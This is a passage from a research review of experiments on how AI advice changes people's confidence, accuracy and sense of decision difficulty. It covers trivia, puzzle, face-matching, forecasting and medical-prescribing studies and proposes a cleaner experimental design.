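A person who is 73.5 per cent sure should answer, because they expect to gain 4.7 cents. Given how confident people with AI felt, it made sense for them to decline so rarely, but their confidence was misplaced. Under the payment rule, paid participants with AI in Study 2 lost about 6 cents per question on average, compared with about 1 cent for those without AI.

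Paying people for accuracy made them use the AI less. In Study 2, participants asked for advice on 4.93 of six questions when they were paid for accuracy, compared with 5.44 when they weren't. In Study 3, the figures were 4.53 and 5.27. The payments improved accuracy in all three experiments for participants with AI, but only in Study 2 for those without it.

The payments had a less consistent effect on willingness to decline. Study 2 showed no detectable change. Marcoccia and colleagues suspected that people had forgotten the payment rule, which appeared only once, so in Studies 3 and 4 they repeated it with every question. Paid participants with AI then declined 7 or 8 per cent of the time instead of 1 or 2 per cent, still far below the rate without AI. The researchers had predicted that payments would encourage declining less when people had AI, but none of the three experiments supported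 this.

With payments, confidence fell by 2.4 points among people with AI, a change too small to distinguish from chance, and rose by 8 points among people without AI. The gap between the two groups therefore shrank by about 10 points, mainly because people without AI became more confident. They had some reason to, since they also got about 6 per cent more of the questions right.

Money changed how people used the AI more than it changed their confidence. But the sums were tiny, and a doctor or an accountant who could lose a license might react differently.

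### What the film experiments leave open

Study 2 asked for confidence after every question, which may have changed how people behaved. When there were no payments, people without AI declined only 17 per cent of the questions, compared with 32 to 44 per cent in the other four experiments. Study 3 dropped the confidence question, and the rate went back up to 32 per cent. The researchers think that having to rate an answer may encourage people to guess. This explanation is reasonable, but it relies on comparing separate experiments rather than randomly assigned groups.

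The confidence ratings also come only from people who had to ask for advice, and people who request an answer may already be inclined to believe it.

All six questions also concern film trivia, which most people know and care little about. A person choosing a medical treatment has more reason to doubt a confident answer and more knowledge of their own to compare it with. Marcoccia and colleagues find it notable that confidence rose so much, because information that conflicts with a person's own view normally lowers their confidence.

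### An AI that is usually right

Taudien and colleagues used data from August 2019, before chatbots became common, to study a more reliable AI. They recruited 458 people online to sort the same 100 photographs into ten categories, some of which were similar dog breeds. Participants earned 5 cents for each correct answer. The AI, an image-recognition program, was right about 77 per cent of the photographs.

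Certainty averaged 3.34 on the four-point scale among the 146 people randomly assigned to receive no advice. It averaged 3.55 among the 160 who saw only the AI's suggestion and 3.42 among the 152 who saw both the suggestion and how certain the AI was.

The rise from 3.34 to 3.55 is about 7 per cent of the scale's range. This is much smaller than the film result, but the advice was also much simpler. The program marked one of the ten categories and gave no reasons, so people can become more confident without reading a fluent explanation.

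Some of the added certainty was probably justified, since people with advice also classified more photographs correctly. The averages can't show how much. By the earlier formula, a rise of 0.21 with an AI that is right 77 per cent of the time means that:

0.77·dC + 0.23·dW = 0.21

This is true if correct and wrong advice both raised certainty by 0.21, but also if correct advice raised it by 0.27 and wrong advice did nothing. In the second case, the mere presence of advice would have no effect.

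The researchers also sorted the results by whether people's final answers were right. Seeing the AI's suggestion was associated with a rise in certainty of 0.26 for wrong answers and 0.11 for right ones. They concluded that advice gives people "false comfort" in their mistakes. They may be right, but sorting by the final answer can produce the same pattern even if nobody feels any surer, as in the earlier example of the 100 questions.

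A comparison by difficulty avoids this problem, because the researchers measured each photograph's difficulty in the group without advice. The AI's suggestion raised certainty more for hard photographs than for easy ones. This may partly reflect the scale, since people were already close to the top of it for the easiest photographs. Even so, the suggestion added the most certainty on the photographs that people were most likely to get wrong without it.

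### Puzzles with a secretly unreliable AI

Researchers have to control when the AI is right to find out whether wrong advice raises confidence as much as correct advice. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, did this with seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose puzzles each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

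Participants with AI had a chat window running OpenAI's GPT-4o beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made the model give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, with a short explanation either way. Participants could ask it as many questions as they liked or ignore it.

The paper's best-known figure for confidence, a rise of 11.7 percentage points, comes from Study 1, which included 359 of the paper's 1,372 participants. In that study, 238 people could use the chat and 121 could not. After finishing all seven puzzles, they rated their overall confidence once, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 77.0 with the chat and 65.3 without it.

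With the AI chat, people's confidence rose about twice as much as their accuracy. People without the chat solved 45.8 per cent of the puzzles. Those with it solved 71.0 per cent when the model had the correct answer and 31.5 per cent when it had the wrong one, an average of about 51 per cent.

The comparison is between having access to the chat and not having it, but people opened the chat for only a little over half of the puzzles. When they opened it and got a wrong answer, they followed that answer about 80 per cent of the time. Reading an answer may therefore have raised confidence by more than 11.7 points.

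Participants rated their confidence once for all seven puzzles, so the effects of correct and wrong advice on confidence can't be compared directly. But chance decided which puzzles came with wrong advice, so some people received more of it than others. Each additional piece of wrong advice was associated with a 1.1-point drop in overall confidence, which the researchers could not distinguish from no change.

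If that estimate is right, someone whose AI was wrong on all seven puzzles would have a confidence of about 73, still 8 points above the group without AI. This is a rough extrapolation, and the data are also compatible with a fall of 2.9 points per puzzle, which would eliminate almost all of the rise.

### Confidence in each puzzle

Study 3 by Shaw and Nave compared confidence with and without AI more directly. Its 450 participants rated their confidence after each puzzle. They had the AI chat for every puzzle except one, which the researchers placed at random. Confidence averaged 82.2 with the chat and 77.5 without it.

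People were about 5 points more confident when they had the AI, with no detectable difference between cases where the model had the correct answer and cases where it had the wrong one. Accuracy, by contrast, was 74.4 per cent with a correct model and 37.7 per cent with a wrong one. These results are consistent with the presence of advice raising confidence regardless of whether the advice was correct.

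These results warrant caution for two reasons. If people left the chat closed for many puzzles, as they did in Study 1, the averages include many answers that no advice could have influenced. This would shrink both the rise in confidence and any difference between correct and wrong advice. The comparison without AI is also unusual, since each person did one puzzle without the chat, before or after doing the others with it. Some may have felt less sure because they no longer had a tool they were used to. People who never had the chat might have felt surer on the same puzzle.

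Study 3 also paid 238 of the participants 20 cents for each correct answer, plus a place in a $20 lottery, and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected the model's wrong answers 42 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for the others. Their confidence did not change reliably. As in the film experiments, people became more careful about following the AI without any clear sign that they felt less sure, though here the feedback may have contributed as much to this caution as the money did.

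When people had the AI, the odds that an answer was right were 22 per cent higher for each additional 10 points of confidence. So people could tell some of their right answers from their wrong ones, even though their average confidence was about the same whether the advice was correct or wrong.

Study 2, which tested time pressure on 485 people, doesn't allow this comparison because all participants had the chat for every puzzle but one and rated their confidence only once, at the end.

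### Forecasts of Olympic matches

Unlike the answer to a trivia question or puzzle, the outcome of a forecast doesn't exist yet when people decide. Shortly before the 2024 Olympic Games, Wunderlich, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting the AI rather than the expert?*, asked 273 people to estimate a team's chance of winning each of a series of football, handball or field hockey matches. People also rated how sure they were of each estimate, from 1 to 6.

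For every match, each participant was randomly assigned to see no further information, a probability labeled as an AI's, or a probability labeled as an expert's. Both labels were false. The researchers derived realistic probabilities from betting odds and shifted them slightly up or down, so that the high and low versions differed by about 15 percentage points.

In Wunderlich and colleagues' study, people were more confident with either label than with no information. The paper reports this only as a difference between averages, and its statistical model leaves out the matches without information. The finding fits the other experiments but is weaker evidence than theirs.

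In a direct comparison of the two labels, confidence was 0.1 points higher with the AI label than with the expert label. This is a small difference on a six-point scale, and it came almost entirely from field hockey, where it was 0.29 points. In football and handball it was close to zero. The experiment therefore gives only slight support to the idea that people feel more confident because advice comes from an AI in particular.

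The advice was a bare number, and whether it was too high or too low made no clear difference to people's confidence, but it did affect their forecasts. Estimates were 4.75 percentage points higher when people saw the high number than when they saw the low one, which is about a third of the gap between the two numbers. Yet 51 per cent said afterwards that neither the AI nor the expert had been helpful.

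### Plans written with and without advice

The event-planning experiments by Colombatto and colleagues show how much random assignment matters when studying confidence. In one study, 200 people chose whether to request AI advice, and did so for 81 per cent of the events. Those who declined it became more confident in their own planning, while those who requested it became more confident in the AI. Because participants chose whether to get advice, this study alone can't establish that taking advice makes people less sure of themselves.

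In the study with 300 people, which randomly assigned who saw the advice, advice increased people's confidence in both the AI and themselves. The earlier pattern probably reflects who chose to decline advice more than the effect of the advice itself. People who declined it tended to be confident in their planning from the start, and finishing a plan alone may have reinforced that confidence.

The advice was mostly useful, but it was incomplete because the researchers had removed one important step from each of the AI's plans. In the free-choice study, plans written with advice covered 55 per cent of the steps in a model answer, compared with 27 per cent for plans written without it. But only 15 per cent of the plans written with advice included the removed step, compared with 30 per cent of those written without it. These figures are only a guide to how good the advice was, because another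 AI model did the scoring and the people who asked for advice may have differed in other ways from those who didn't.

Everyone who received advice for an event saw the same plan, apart from its layout, so the randomized study can't show whether a poor plan would have made people just as confident.

### Why the rises differ so much in size

The measured rises in confidence run from about 5 to 46 points on a 0 to 100 scale, and tend to be larger where people started out less sure. Converting the four-step scale used by Taudien and colleagues to the same range makes this pattern easier to see.

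| Experiment | Confidence without AI | Rise with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Films, unpaid (Marcoccia and colleagues) | 30 | 46 |
| Films, paid (Marcoccia and colleagues) | 38 | 36 |
| Puzzles, one overall rating (Shaw and Nave) | 65 | 12 |
| Puzzles, a rating for each (Shaw and Nave) | 78 | 5 |
| Photographs (Taudien and colleagues) | 78 | 7 |

Confidence rose less for the puzzles and photographs partly because it started higher, and someone already at 78 can rise by at most 22 points. But the rise was also smaller as a share of the possible increase. In the unpaid film experiment, people with AI moved about two thirds of the way from the unaided average to complete certainty, compared with between a fifth and a third of the way for the puzzles and photographs.

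This is not firm evidence, because the experiments differ in too many other ways. For instance, people asked for advice on nine out of ten film questions but on only about half of the puzzles. The photograph results are more convincing because the same people judged hard and easy items with the same AI, and their confidence rose more on the hard ones. If the pattern holds, an assistant will raise users' confidence most on subjects they know little about, where they are also least able to notice its mistakes.

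Of the experiments above, only Shaw and Nave's Study 3 measured confidence separately with no advice, correct advice and wrong advice, and each participant got just one puzzle without advice.

| Study | Comparison without advice? | Correct advice? | Wrong advice? | What confidence did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marcoccia and colleagues, Study 2 | Yes | Almost none | Yes | Rose from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100 without payments, and from 37.7 to 73.5 with them |
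| Taudien and colleagues | Yes | Yes, for 77% of photographs | Yes, for 23% | Rose from 3.34 to 3.55 out of 4, or to 3.42 when people also saw the AI's certainty |
| Shaw and Nave, Study 1 | Yes | Yes, for about half of the puzzles | Yes, for about half | Rose from 65.3 to 77.0 out of 100, in one overall rating |
| Shaw and Nave, Study 3 | One puzzle per person | Yes | Yes | Rose from 77.5 to 82.2 out of 100, with no detectable difference between correct and wrong advice |
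| Wunderlich and colleagues | Yes, for randomly chosen matches | No, all numbers slightly too high or too low | Only slightly wrong | Higher with either label than with no information, but untested; 0.1 points out of 6 higher for "AI" than for "expert" |
| Colombatto and colleagues, randomized study | Yes | Mostly sound, with one step missing | No separate group | Rose, both in oneself and in the AI |

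## Agreement and disagreement with the advice

People usually can't tell whether an AI's answer is right, but they can immediately tell whether it matches what they already thought. A match may make them more confident and a mismatch less confident, regardless of which answer is correct. If so, the average increases in confidence described so far may combine increases and decreases, in proportions that depend on how often the AI's answers matched people's own.

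### Agreement is not correctness

Advice *agrees* with a user when it matches the answer they held before seeing it, and *contradicts* them when it differs. For example, if an AI says the capital of Australia is Canberra, its advice agrees with a user who already thought so and contradicts one who thought it was Sydney.

| What the user already thought | AI says "Canberra" (correct) | AI says "Sydney" (wrong) |
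|---|---|---|
| Canberra | Agrees | Contradicts |
| Sydney | Contradicts | Agrees |
| No idea | Neither | Neither |

If a user already believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, wrong advice (Sydney) reassures them and correct advice (Canberra) challenges them. Advice neither reassures nor challenges a user who has no earlier answer for it to match or oppose.

Agreement also differs from *acceptance*, which means ending up with the AI's answer. Someone who first thought "Sydney" and switched to "Canberra" after reading the AI's answer has accepted advice that contradicted their first answer.

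Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, measured how often people agreed with the AI and were wrong, or disagreed and were right. In their final experiment, 86 participants decided whether two photographs showed the same man. For a third of the pairs, participants answered first and saw the AI's verdict only if it contradicted them. The researchers had explained this rule, so participants could infer from the absence of advice that the AI agreed.

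The AI was right about 92.5 per cent of the pairs. It matched people's first answers on 89 per cent of the pairs it got right and on 26 per cent of those it got wrong. It follows that the AI was right about 98 per cent of the time when it agreed with someone and about 64 per cent of the time when it contradicted them. Agreement was therefore a good sign that an answer was right, but in about 2 per cent of all cases the person and the AI made the same mistake.

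These rates depend on the task. Most people are good at comparing faces, so wrong advice usually contradicted their own judgment. On a question with a popular misconception, such as the capital of Australia, wrong advice would match people's own answers much more often.

### What contradiction does to confidence

Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld of Ivey Business School ran an experiment in which the supposed AI always disagreed. *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) describes the work, which appeared in *Decision Support Systems* in August 2026. Each of the 440 participants had a short conversation with another person and decided how much money to give them. They then predicted how much the other person had given in return and rated their confidence in that prediction.

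Participants made an estimate and rated their confidence in it. They then saw another estimate, labeled as an AI's, which the researchers had deliberately set above or below their own. After making a final prediction, they rated their confidence again. Confidence fell on average, and it fell further among people who rejected the second estimate, so people can keep an answer while becoming less sure of it.

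The design fits the question well, because neither chance nor knowledge determined who met with disagreement. But Salvador points out that every group received advice, so some of the fall in confidence may have come from thinking about the prediction a second time. No group received an estimate that matched their own, so it is also unknown whether agreement would have raised confidence. Salvador reports that confidence fell, but not by how much.

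The result is also hard to reconcile with the conversation experiments by Heath and Gonzalez, in which people who learned that others disagreed with them rarely felt less sure. People in a conversation may persuade themselves by defending their views aloud. People may also expect an AI to know more than a fellow participant does. Neither study tests these explanations.

Kokje and colleagues asked participants to rate their confidence from 1 to 7, but only after the AI had contradicted their first decision and they had made a second one. Participants were most confident when they had rejected wrong advice, and less confident when they had made a mistake by accepting wrong advice or rejecting correct advice. Those who had replaced a wrong answer with the AI's correct one were no more confident than those who had made a mistake.

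This finding is compatible with the larger fall in confidence among people who rejected advice in the money experiment, because it concerns where confidence ended up, not how far it fell. Suppose one person starts at 90 out of 100, rejects the advice and drops to 75, while another starts at 50, accepts it and drops to 48. The first person lost more confidence but is still much more confident than the second.

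Kokje and colleagues collected no confidence ratings before the advice in the face-matching task, so their data can't show whether advice that contradicted people lowered their confidence. People who kept their first answer were probably more confident in it from the start.

### Siding with an advisor, or simply being right

People often report more confidence in decisions that match the advice they received. This doesn't necessarily mean that agreement itself raises confidence, because decisions that match good advice also tend to be correct, and people can often sense when they are correct.

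*Perceptual judgments are resistant to the advisor's perceived level of trustworthiness* (Van der Biest, Verschooren and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that makes it possible to estimate the two influences separately. In it, 199 people watched clouds of moving dots and judged whether the dots were drifting left or right. Shortly after the dots appeared, a computer-generated animated face said "left" or "right". The experiment presented the faces as advisors, not as an AI. On the hard trials, where only a small share of the dots moved together, the advice was correct 78 per cent of the time.

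| Hard trials | Confidence when siding with the advisor | Confidence when going against the advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice | 70.0 (decision right) | 56.5 (decision wrong) |
| Wrong advice | 60.0 (decision wrong) | 66.8 (decision right) |

People who agreed with correct advice were 13.5 points more confident than people who disagreed with it, while people who agreed with wrong advice were 6.8 points less confident than people who disagreed with it. In both cases, the people who had decided correctly were more confident.

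Suppose that being right adds *r* points of confidence, that siding with the advisor adds *s* points, and that the two simply add together. Then:

r + s = 13.5

r − s = 6.8

This gives an *r* of about 10 and an *s* of about 3. On these assumptions, most of the extra confidence on the correct-advice trials came from people having judged the dots correctly, and only a little came from the advisor agreeing with them.

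The estimate is rough because it groups decisions by what people did after hearing the advice, and the four groups may differ in other ways. The advice also arrived while people were still watching the dots, and Van der Biest and colleagues did not record what participants thought before it came. Someone who sided with the advisor may have already agreed or may have deferred, and the two could have opposite effects on confidence.

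The results show that average confidence can reveal little. People sided with the advisor on 79 per cent of the hard trials with correct advice and 39 per cent of those with wrong advice. Weighting the figures in the table by these shares gives an average confidence of about 67 with correct advice and 64 with wrong advice, while accuracy was 79 and 61 per cent respectively.

### Confidence that stayed flat

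*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found almost no change in confidence in an experiment where the AI largely contradicted the participants, although a clear fall would be expected if contradiction lowers confidence. The participants were 27 master's students, who worked on puzzles in which one panel was missing from a grid of shapes. For each puzzle, they answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and finally saw an explanation, which was either a written rationale or a heatmap of the parts of the image that had most influenced the AI. They could revise their answer and their confidence at each step, and the screen showed that the AI had been right about 76 per cent of the time in the past.

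| Stage | Confidence (1 to 5) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 3.66 | 37.0% |
| After the AI's answer | 3.61 | 49.8% |
| After the explanation | 3.81 | 48.8% |

The AI's answer improved accuracy by about 13 points but did not change confidence. Adding the explanation raised confidence by 0.2, or 5 per cent of the scale's range, without improving accuracy. Taken alone, the middle row suggests that seeing an AI's answer doesn't make people more confident, contrary to most of the experiments in the previous section.

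The rule for ending each block of puzzles may explain this. The students worked through two blocks of up to eight puzzles, and each block ended once the AI had contradicted the student's first answer four times. A supplementary analysis covers 206 responses, all from puzzles on which the student and the AI had disagreed. Accuracy on those puzzles works out at about 50 per cent after the AI's answer and 49 per cent after the explanation. These figures are so close to those in the table that the table probably covers only disagreements. If so, the average leaves out the cases in which the AI agreed with the student, when confidence was most likely to rise.

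Among students who gave the lowest initial confidence rating, 82 per cent switched to the AI's answer, compared with 36 per cent of those who gave the highest. This may explain why confidence didn't fall. Unsure students may have gained some confidence by switching, which could have offset any confidence that surer students lost by keeping an answer the AI disagreed with. Cohen and colleagues don't report confidence separately for students who switched and students who didn't, so this is a conjecture.

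With 27 students, the experiment could also have missed a small fall in confidence. Since nobody rated their confidence three times without advice, part of the final rise may have come from repetition. The flat result is a reason to doubt that contradictory advice has a large average effect on confidence, but it is little evidence about the effect of advice that agrees.

### Several AIs that disagree with each other

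When a person consults several AIs, some may agree with him and others may not. In *More Isn't Always Better*, people made yes-or-no predictions about a stranger's income, a defendant's chance of reoffending or the outcome of a speed date. Some received advice from panels of three or five AIs.

Confidence rose by between 0.4 and 0.5 on a seven-point scale when all three AIs in a panel gave the same prediction, and fell by about 0.2 when one of the three gave a different one. The pattern was the same for all three kinds of prediction.

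Panels of five AIs also raised confidence when they were unanimous. A three-to-two split lowered it by 0.6 for incomes and 0.4 for reoffending, with no reliable change for dates. But when four AIs agreed and one dissented, confidence didn't fall. A lone dissenter seems to matter less when more AIs disagree with it.

These figures describe agreement among the AIs, not agreement with the user. With only two possible answers, a split panel always contains at least one AI that supports the user and one that contradicts them. A unanimous panel does one or the other, and the confidence figures combine both cases. When a unanimous panel of three contradicted people, they switched to its answer between 56 and 84 per cent of the time, depending on the task. Some of the rise in confidence may therefore have come from people who had just changed their minds.

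The experiment also gives a real example of opposite changes partly cancelling out in an average. Among people who made predictions about speed dates with three AIs, confidence rose by 0.13 overall, but it rose by 0.40 when the AIs were unanimous and fell by 0.22 when they were split.

### How an average hides the difference

Suppose that advice adds 15 points to a person's confidence when it agrees with them and removes 10 when it contradicts them. These figures are invented. If a share *q* of the advice agrees, the average change is:

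15q − 10(1 − q) = 25q − 10

When 80 per cent of the advice agrees with the person, confidence rises by an average of 10 points. When 40 per cent agrees, the average change is zero, even though the advice has changed the person's confidence on every question. A researcher who saw only the second average might conclude that advice has no effect on confidence.

Under this formula, the AI's accuracy affects confidence only by changing how often the advice agrees with the user. An assistant that tended to repeat its users' existing beliefs would therefore make them more confident than a more accurate assistant that sometimes corrected them.

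Agreement can also make it look as though people are responding to correctness. In the face-matching experiment, the AI agreed with 89 per cent of people's first answers when it was right and 26 per cent when it was wrong. Putting those shares into the formula gives:

dC = 25 × 0.894 − 10 = 12.3

dW = 25 × 0.256 − 10 = −3.6

Correct advice would raise confidence by about 12 points and wrong advice would lower it by about 4. A researcher would find a correctness effect of 16 points, even though the people in this calculation respond only to whether the AI agrees with them. They need to know enough about faces for wrong advice to conflict with what they already think, but they don't need to be able to recognize a bad answer.

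Incorrect AI advice may also lower confidence in medicine. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of clinicians who used AI advice. Thirteen analyzed correct and incorrect advice separately. Two of these found that incorrect advice lowered clinicians' confidence in their decisions, and one did not. This evidence is thin, but it contrasts with the film experiments, in which mostly wrong advice raised confidence sharply.

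The clinicians' expertise may explain the difference. If a radiologist has seen a fracture on an X-ray, an AI that reports "no fracture" contradicts them. The same wrong advice might reassure a trainee who had missed the fracture or had no opinion. To tell whether clinicians react to the error itself or to the disagreement, researchers would need to know what each clinician thought before seeing the advice.

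### Why wrong answers about films still raised confidence

Most people who saw a wrong AI answer about the color of a cartoon turtle probably had no firm belief for it to contradict. Participants without AI rated their confidence at about 30 out of 100 when no money was at stake, which suggests that many were guessing or had no answer.

A large average rise is then compatible with contradiction lowering confidence. Imagine 100 questions answered with wrong advice. On 70 of them, people have no real answer of their own, and the advice raises their confidence by 65 points. On 25, it contradicts a belief and lowers confidence by 10, and on 5 it matches a mistaken belief and raises confidence by 15. The average rise is:

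(70 × 65 − 25 × 10 + 5 × 15) ÷ 100 = about 44 points

This is close to the 46 points in the film experiment, although the numbers here are invented to show that such a result is possible.

Other experiments support part of this explanation. In Cohen and colleagues' puzzle study, students gave up answers they were unsure of much more readily than answers they held firmly. Salvador reports a similar pattern in the money experiment among participants whose confidence was a good guide to their accuracy. Of these, 48 per cent of the less confident moved towards the AI's estimate, compared with 14 per cent of the more confident. But both results concern whether people moved towards the advice, and someone can adopt an answer without feeling sure of it. In the face-matching experiment, people who accepted correct advice did not end up especially confident.

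There is also some evidence against the explanation. Some people in the film experiments gave up answers they would have got right alone, and the advice seems to have contradicted them.

The wrong advice may not have felt like a contradiction, though, because participants could ask for advice before committing to an answer. A person who would have remembered the cat after a minute's thought may have read "a capuchin monkey" after ten seconds, before "cat" had come to mind.

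### An experiment that would settle it

A direct test would ask people for an answer and a confidence rating before any advice, and let them say they have no idea. Researchers would then randomly show them advice that matched their answer, advice that contradicted it, or no advice, and ask them to answer again. Without random assignment, agreement would be more common on easy questions.

Researchers can't vary agreement and correctness completely independently, because when a person's first answer is correct, advice that agrees with it is correct and advice that contradicts it is wrong. When the first answer is wrong, however, the AI can repeat the mistake, give the right answer or offer a different mistake, which lets researchers compare the effects of agreement and correctness. If repeating the mistake raises confidence more than giving the right answer does, agreement affects confidence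 more than correctness does. If the right answer and the different mistake lower confidence equally, people are responding to the contradiction and not to the quality of the advice.

People with no idea of the answer would see correct advice, wrong advice or no advice. If the explanation for the film results is right, wrong advice should make these people much more confident, while people who began with a firm answer should become less confident or change little. If wrong advice also made people with a firm answer much more confident, the explanation would be wrong, and a confident-sounding answer would seem to raise confidence even in people it contradicts.

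Asking people for a first answer could itself change the result, because it makes them think of one. The researchers could check this by adding two groups that give no first answer, one with wrong advice and one with none. If wrong advice raised confidence much more without a first answer than with one, much of the film effect would depend on advice arriving before people had worked out what they thought.

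## How difficult the decision feels

Suppose a woman is choosing between a job with better pay and one nearer to her parents, and she takes the better-paid job after an AI recommends it. To find out whether the advice made the choice feel easier, a researcher would ask her how hard it was to decide and compare her rating with those of people who chose without advice. Few researchers have done this. Most have instead asked about effort or workload, or timed people, and all of these can change when the difficulty of the decision does not.

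### What perceived difficulty is not

Perceived difficulty is a person's own rating of how hard it was to decide, and it doesn't require a right answer. Choosing a job, for example, has no objective difficulty because there is no unaided error rate to measure, but a person may still find the choice hard.

When people work alone, perceived difficulty usually matches objective difficulty. In *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, participants estimated how many people were in a photograph. They were less accurate, less confident and slower on the harder photographs, and the researchers concluded that participants had noticed the difference in difficulty. These measures are less useful as signs of difficulty once people have advice. Wrong advice could make someone faster and more confident but less accurate, so their speed would suggest that the question was easy even though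 their accuracy suggested it was hard.

*Mental effort* is how much work a person put into a decision, whereas difficulty is how much work the decision seemed to need. Someone who gives up on a riddle after ten seconds may call it extremely difficult and truthfully say they made almost no effort.

The time a decision takes depends on reading and typing as well as thinking. *Multimodal perceptual curation for cognitive autonomy in Generation Z decision making* describes a task in which people had five seconds to choose between two equivalent products, such as two brands of portable charger. Sometimes one product had a "Recommended for You" badge. The researchers recorded reaction times but caution that the task did not directly measure cognitive load. A quicker choice might mean that the badge made choosing easier, or that people looked less carefully at the other product.

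Conflict between attractive options is one cause of difficulty, as in the job choice, where each offer has something the other lacks. A film question is hard because people don't know the answer. Advice can supply an answer to the film question, right or wrong. It can't remove the differences between the job offers, but it may give the woman a reason to stop weighing them.

### Workload scales

Much of the evidence on how easy decisions feel comes from the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that Hart and Staveland developed at NASA in the 1980s. Its six scales cover mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. *Synthetic TLX* (2026) reports that 522 papers at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, used the questionnaire between 2006 and 2024.

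None of these questions directly measures how hard it was to choose, and two of them come close to measuring confidence. In the version that clinicians filled in for *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), the performance question is about how successful they think they were, and the frustration question is partly about how "insecure" they felt. A doctor who becomes surer of her diagnosis may therefore report a lower workload, even if the diagnosis was just as hard to make.

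### Three questions that sound alike

A researcher could ask someone who has just answered a film question with an AI's help:

- "How hard was this question?"
- "How hard was it to decide just now?"
- "How hard would it be without help?"

The man who saw the AI's suggestion, "a capuchin monkey", might answer the three difficulty questions with ratings of 6, 2 and 6 out of 7. He thinks the question he was given was obscure, but he had no trouble answering it with the suggestion in front of him. Someone who answered without the AI might give three 6s. Only their second ratings differ, so a researcher who asked only for the first could conclude that advice doesn't affect perceived difficulty.

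To answer the third question, people must imagine working without the AI, and they tend to overestimate how hard that would be. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, used 24 short tasks, such as adding 27 and 56 or naming an Olympic medalist. Some participants predicted how much time and effort the tasks would take, and others did them, either alone or with an AI chatbot.

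| | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Effort alone (1 to 7) | 2.66 | 2.36 |
| Effort with AI (1 to 7) | 1.76 | 1.74 |
| Time alone | 99 seconds | 94 seconds |
| Time with AI | 43 seconds | 86 seconds |

People predicted their effort with AI almost exactly but overestimated the effort of working alone, so they expected the AI to save them 0.90 points of effort when it saved 0.62. They judged their unaided speed well but expected the AI to be twice as fast as it was. On the easier tasks, using the AI took about 10 seconds longer than working alone.

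Experience with AI did not correct the mistake about time. In a further experiment, Yu and colleagues had some people do two tasks with AI and others do them alone, then let everyone choose whether to use AI for two easy ones. Those who had started with AI chose it for 44.5 per cent of the later tasks, compared with 27.7 per cent for the others, and were less inclined to think working alone would be faster.

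When people are asked whether an AI helped, they have to compare the decisions they made with decisions they imagine making alone. The final questionnaire in *More Isn't Always Better* included one such question, "Did the AI support help reduce the burden of decision-making?" This question makes no sense for a group without AI, so it can't be used to measure the effect of having AI advice.

### General practitioners and wrong recommendations

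To test directly whether the presence of AI advice affects how difficult a decision feels, a study would include a no-advice group, both correct and wrong AI advice, and a question about how hard it was to decide. *Herding-like behaviour in medical decision making* (Stoffel, Spencer and colleagues, 2024) comes close to this design, but the advice in that study came from other doctors and was always wrong.

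Researchers showed 475 general practitioners (GPs) in England two invented cases: a 70-year-old who had trouble sleeping and a 27-year-old woman who had been coughing for ten days. Clinical guidelines favored not prescribing medication in either case. For each case, the researchers randomly assigned each GP to see no recommendation, a fellow GP's recommendation to prescribe, or a specialist's. The recommended drugs were sleeping tablets for the first patient and antibiotics for the second.

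After each case, the GPs answered two questions on five-point scales: "How difficult was it for you to make the recommendation?" and "How much effort did you put into making the recommendation?" The table gives the odds of a higher rating relative to GPs who saw no recommendation, so a figure above 1 means the decision felt harder or took more effort.

| | No advice | Fellow GP's advice | Specialist's advice |
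|---|---|---|---|
| **Sleeping tablets** | | | |
| Prescribed them | 55.6% | 36.6% | 73.8% |
| Odds of higher difficulty | 1 | 1.16 | 0.71 |
| Odds of higher effort | 1 | 1.37 | 0.63 |
| **Antibiotics** | | | |
| Prescribed them | 12.4% | 10.1% | 24.0% |
| Odds of higher difficulty | 1 | 1.63 | 2.61 |
| Odds of higher effort | 1 | 0.99 | 0.77 |

Wrong advice made the antibiotics decision feel harder, especially when it came from a specialist. If, hypothetically, 20 per cent of GPs without advice had rated the decision at least moderately difficult, an odds ratio of 2.61 would mean that about 39 per cent of those with a specialist's advice did so. For sleeping tablets, neither change in difficulty was distinguishable from chance.

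Disagreement with the advice may explain why the two cases differ. Without advice, 88 per cent of GPs refused to prescribe antibiotics, but more than half prescribed sleeping tablets. A recommendation to prescribe therefore contradicted what most GPs would have done in the antibiotics case, but often matched what they would have done in the sleeping tablets case. But the cases also differ in other ways, and Stoffel and colleagues did not ask the GPs for an answer before showing them the advice.

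The ratings also show that people can find a decision harder without reporting more effort. GPs who received advice about antibiotics found the decision harder but did not report putting more effort into it. When the advice came from a specialist, they reported less effort, but the difference was not reliable.

This experiment measured the effect of wrong advice on difficulty (dW) but not the effect of correct advice (dC). Correct advice not to prescribe antibiotics would have agreed with most of the GPs and may well have made the decision easier. The two effects would then have opposite signs, so there would be no presence effect common to both. In contrast, people who have no idea what color a cartoon turtle is might find the question easier when given any answer, right or wrong. An experiment with both correct and wrong advice could test these predictions.

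### Effort and time with an AI

*Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) also reports a companion study in which 836 people did similar tasks. They were randomly assigned to work alone or with a chat window with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The two groups took about the same time, but average effort was 0.61 points lower on a seven-point scale for those with AI.

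The correlation between time and effort was only 0.26, so differences in time accounted for about 7 per cent of the variation in effort. A company that judged its assistant by speed alone would therefore miss most of the variation in how easy decisions feel to users.

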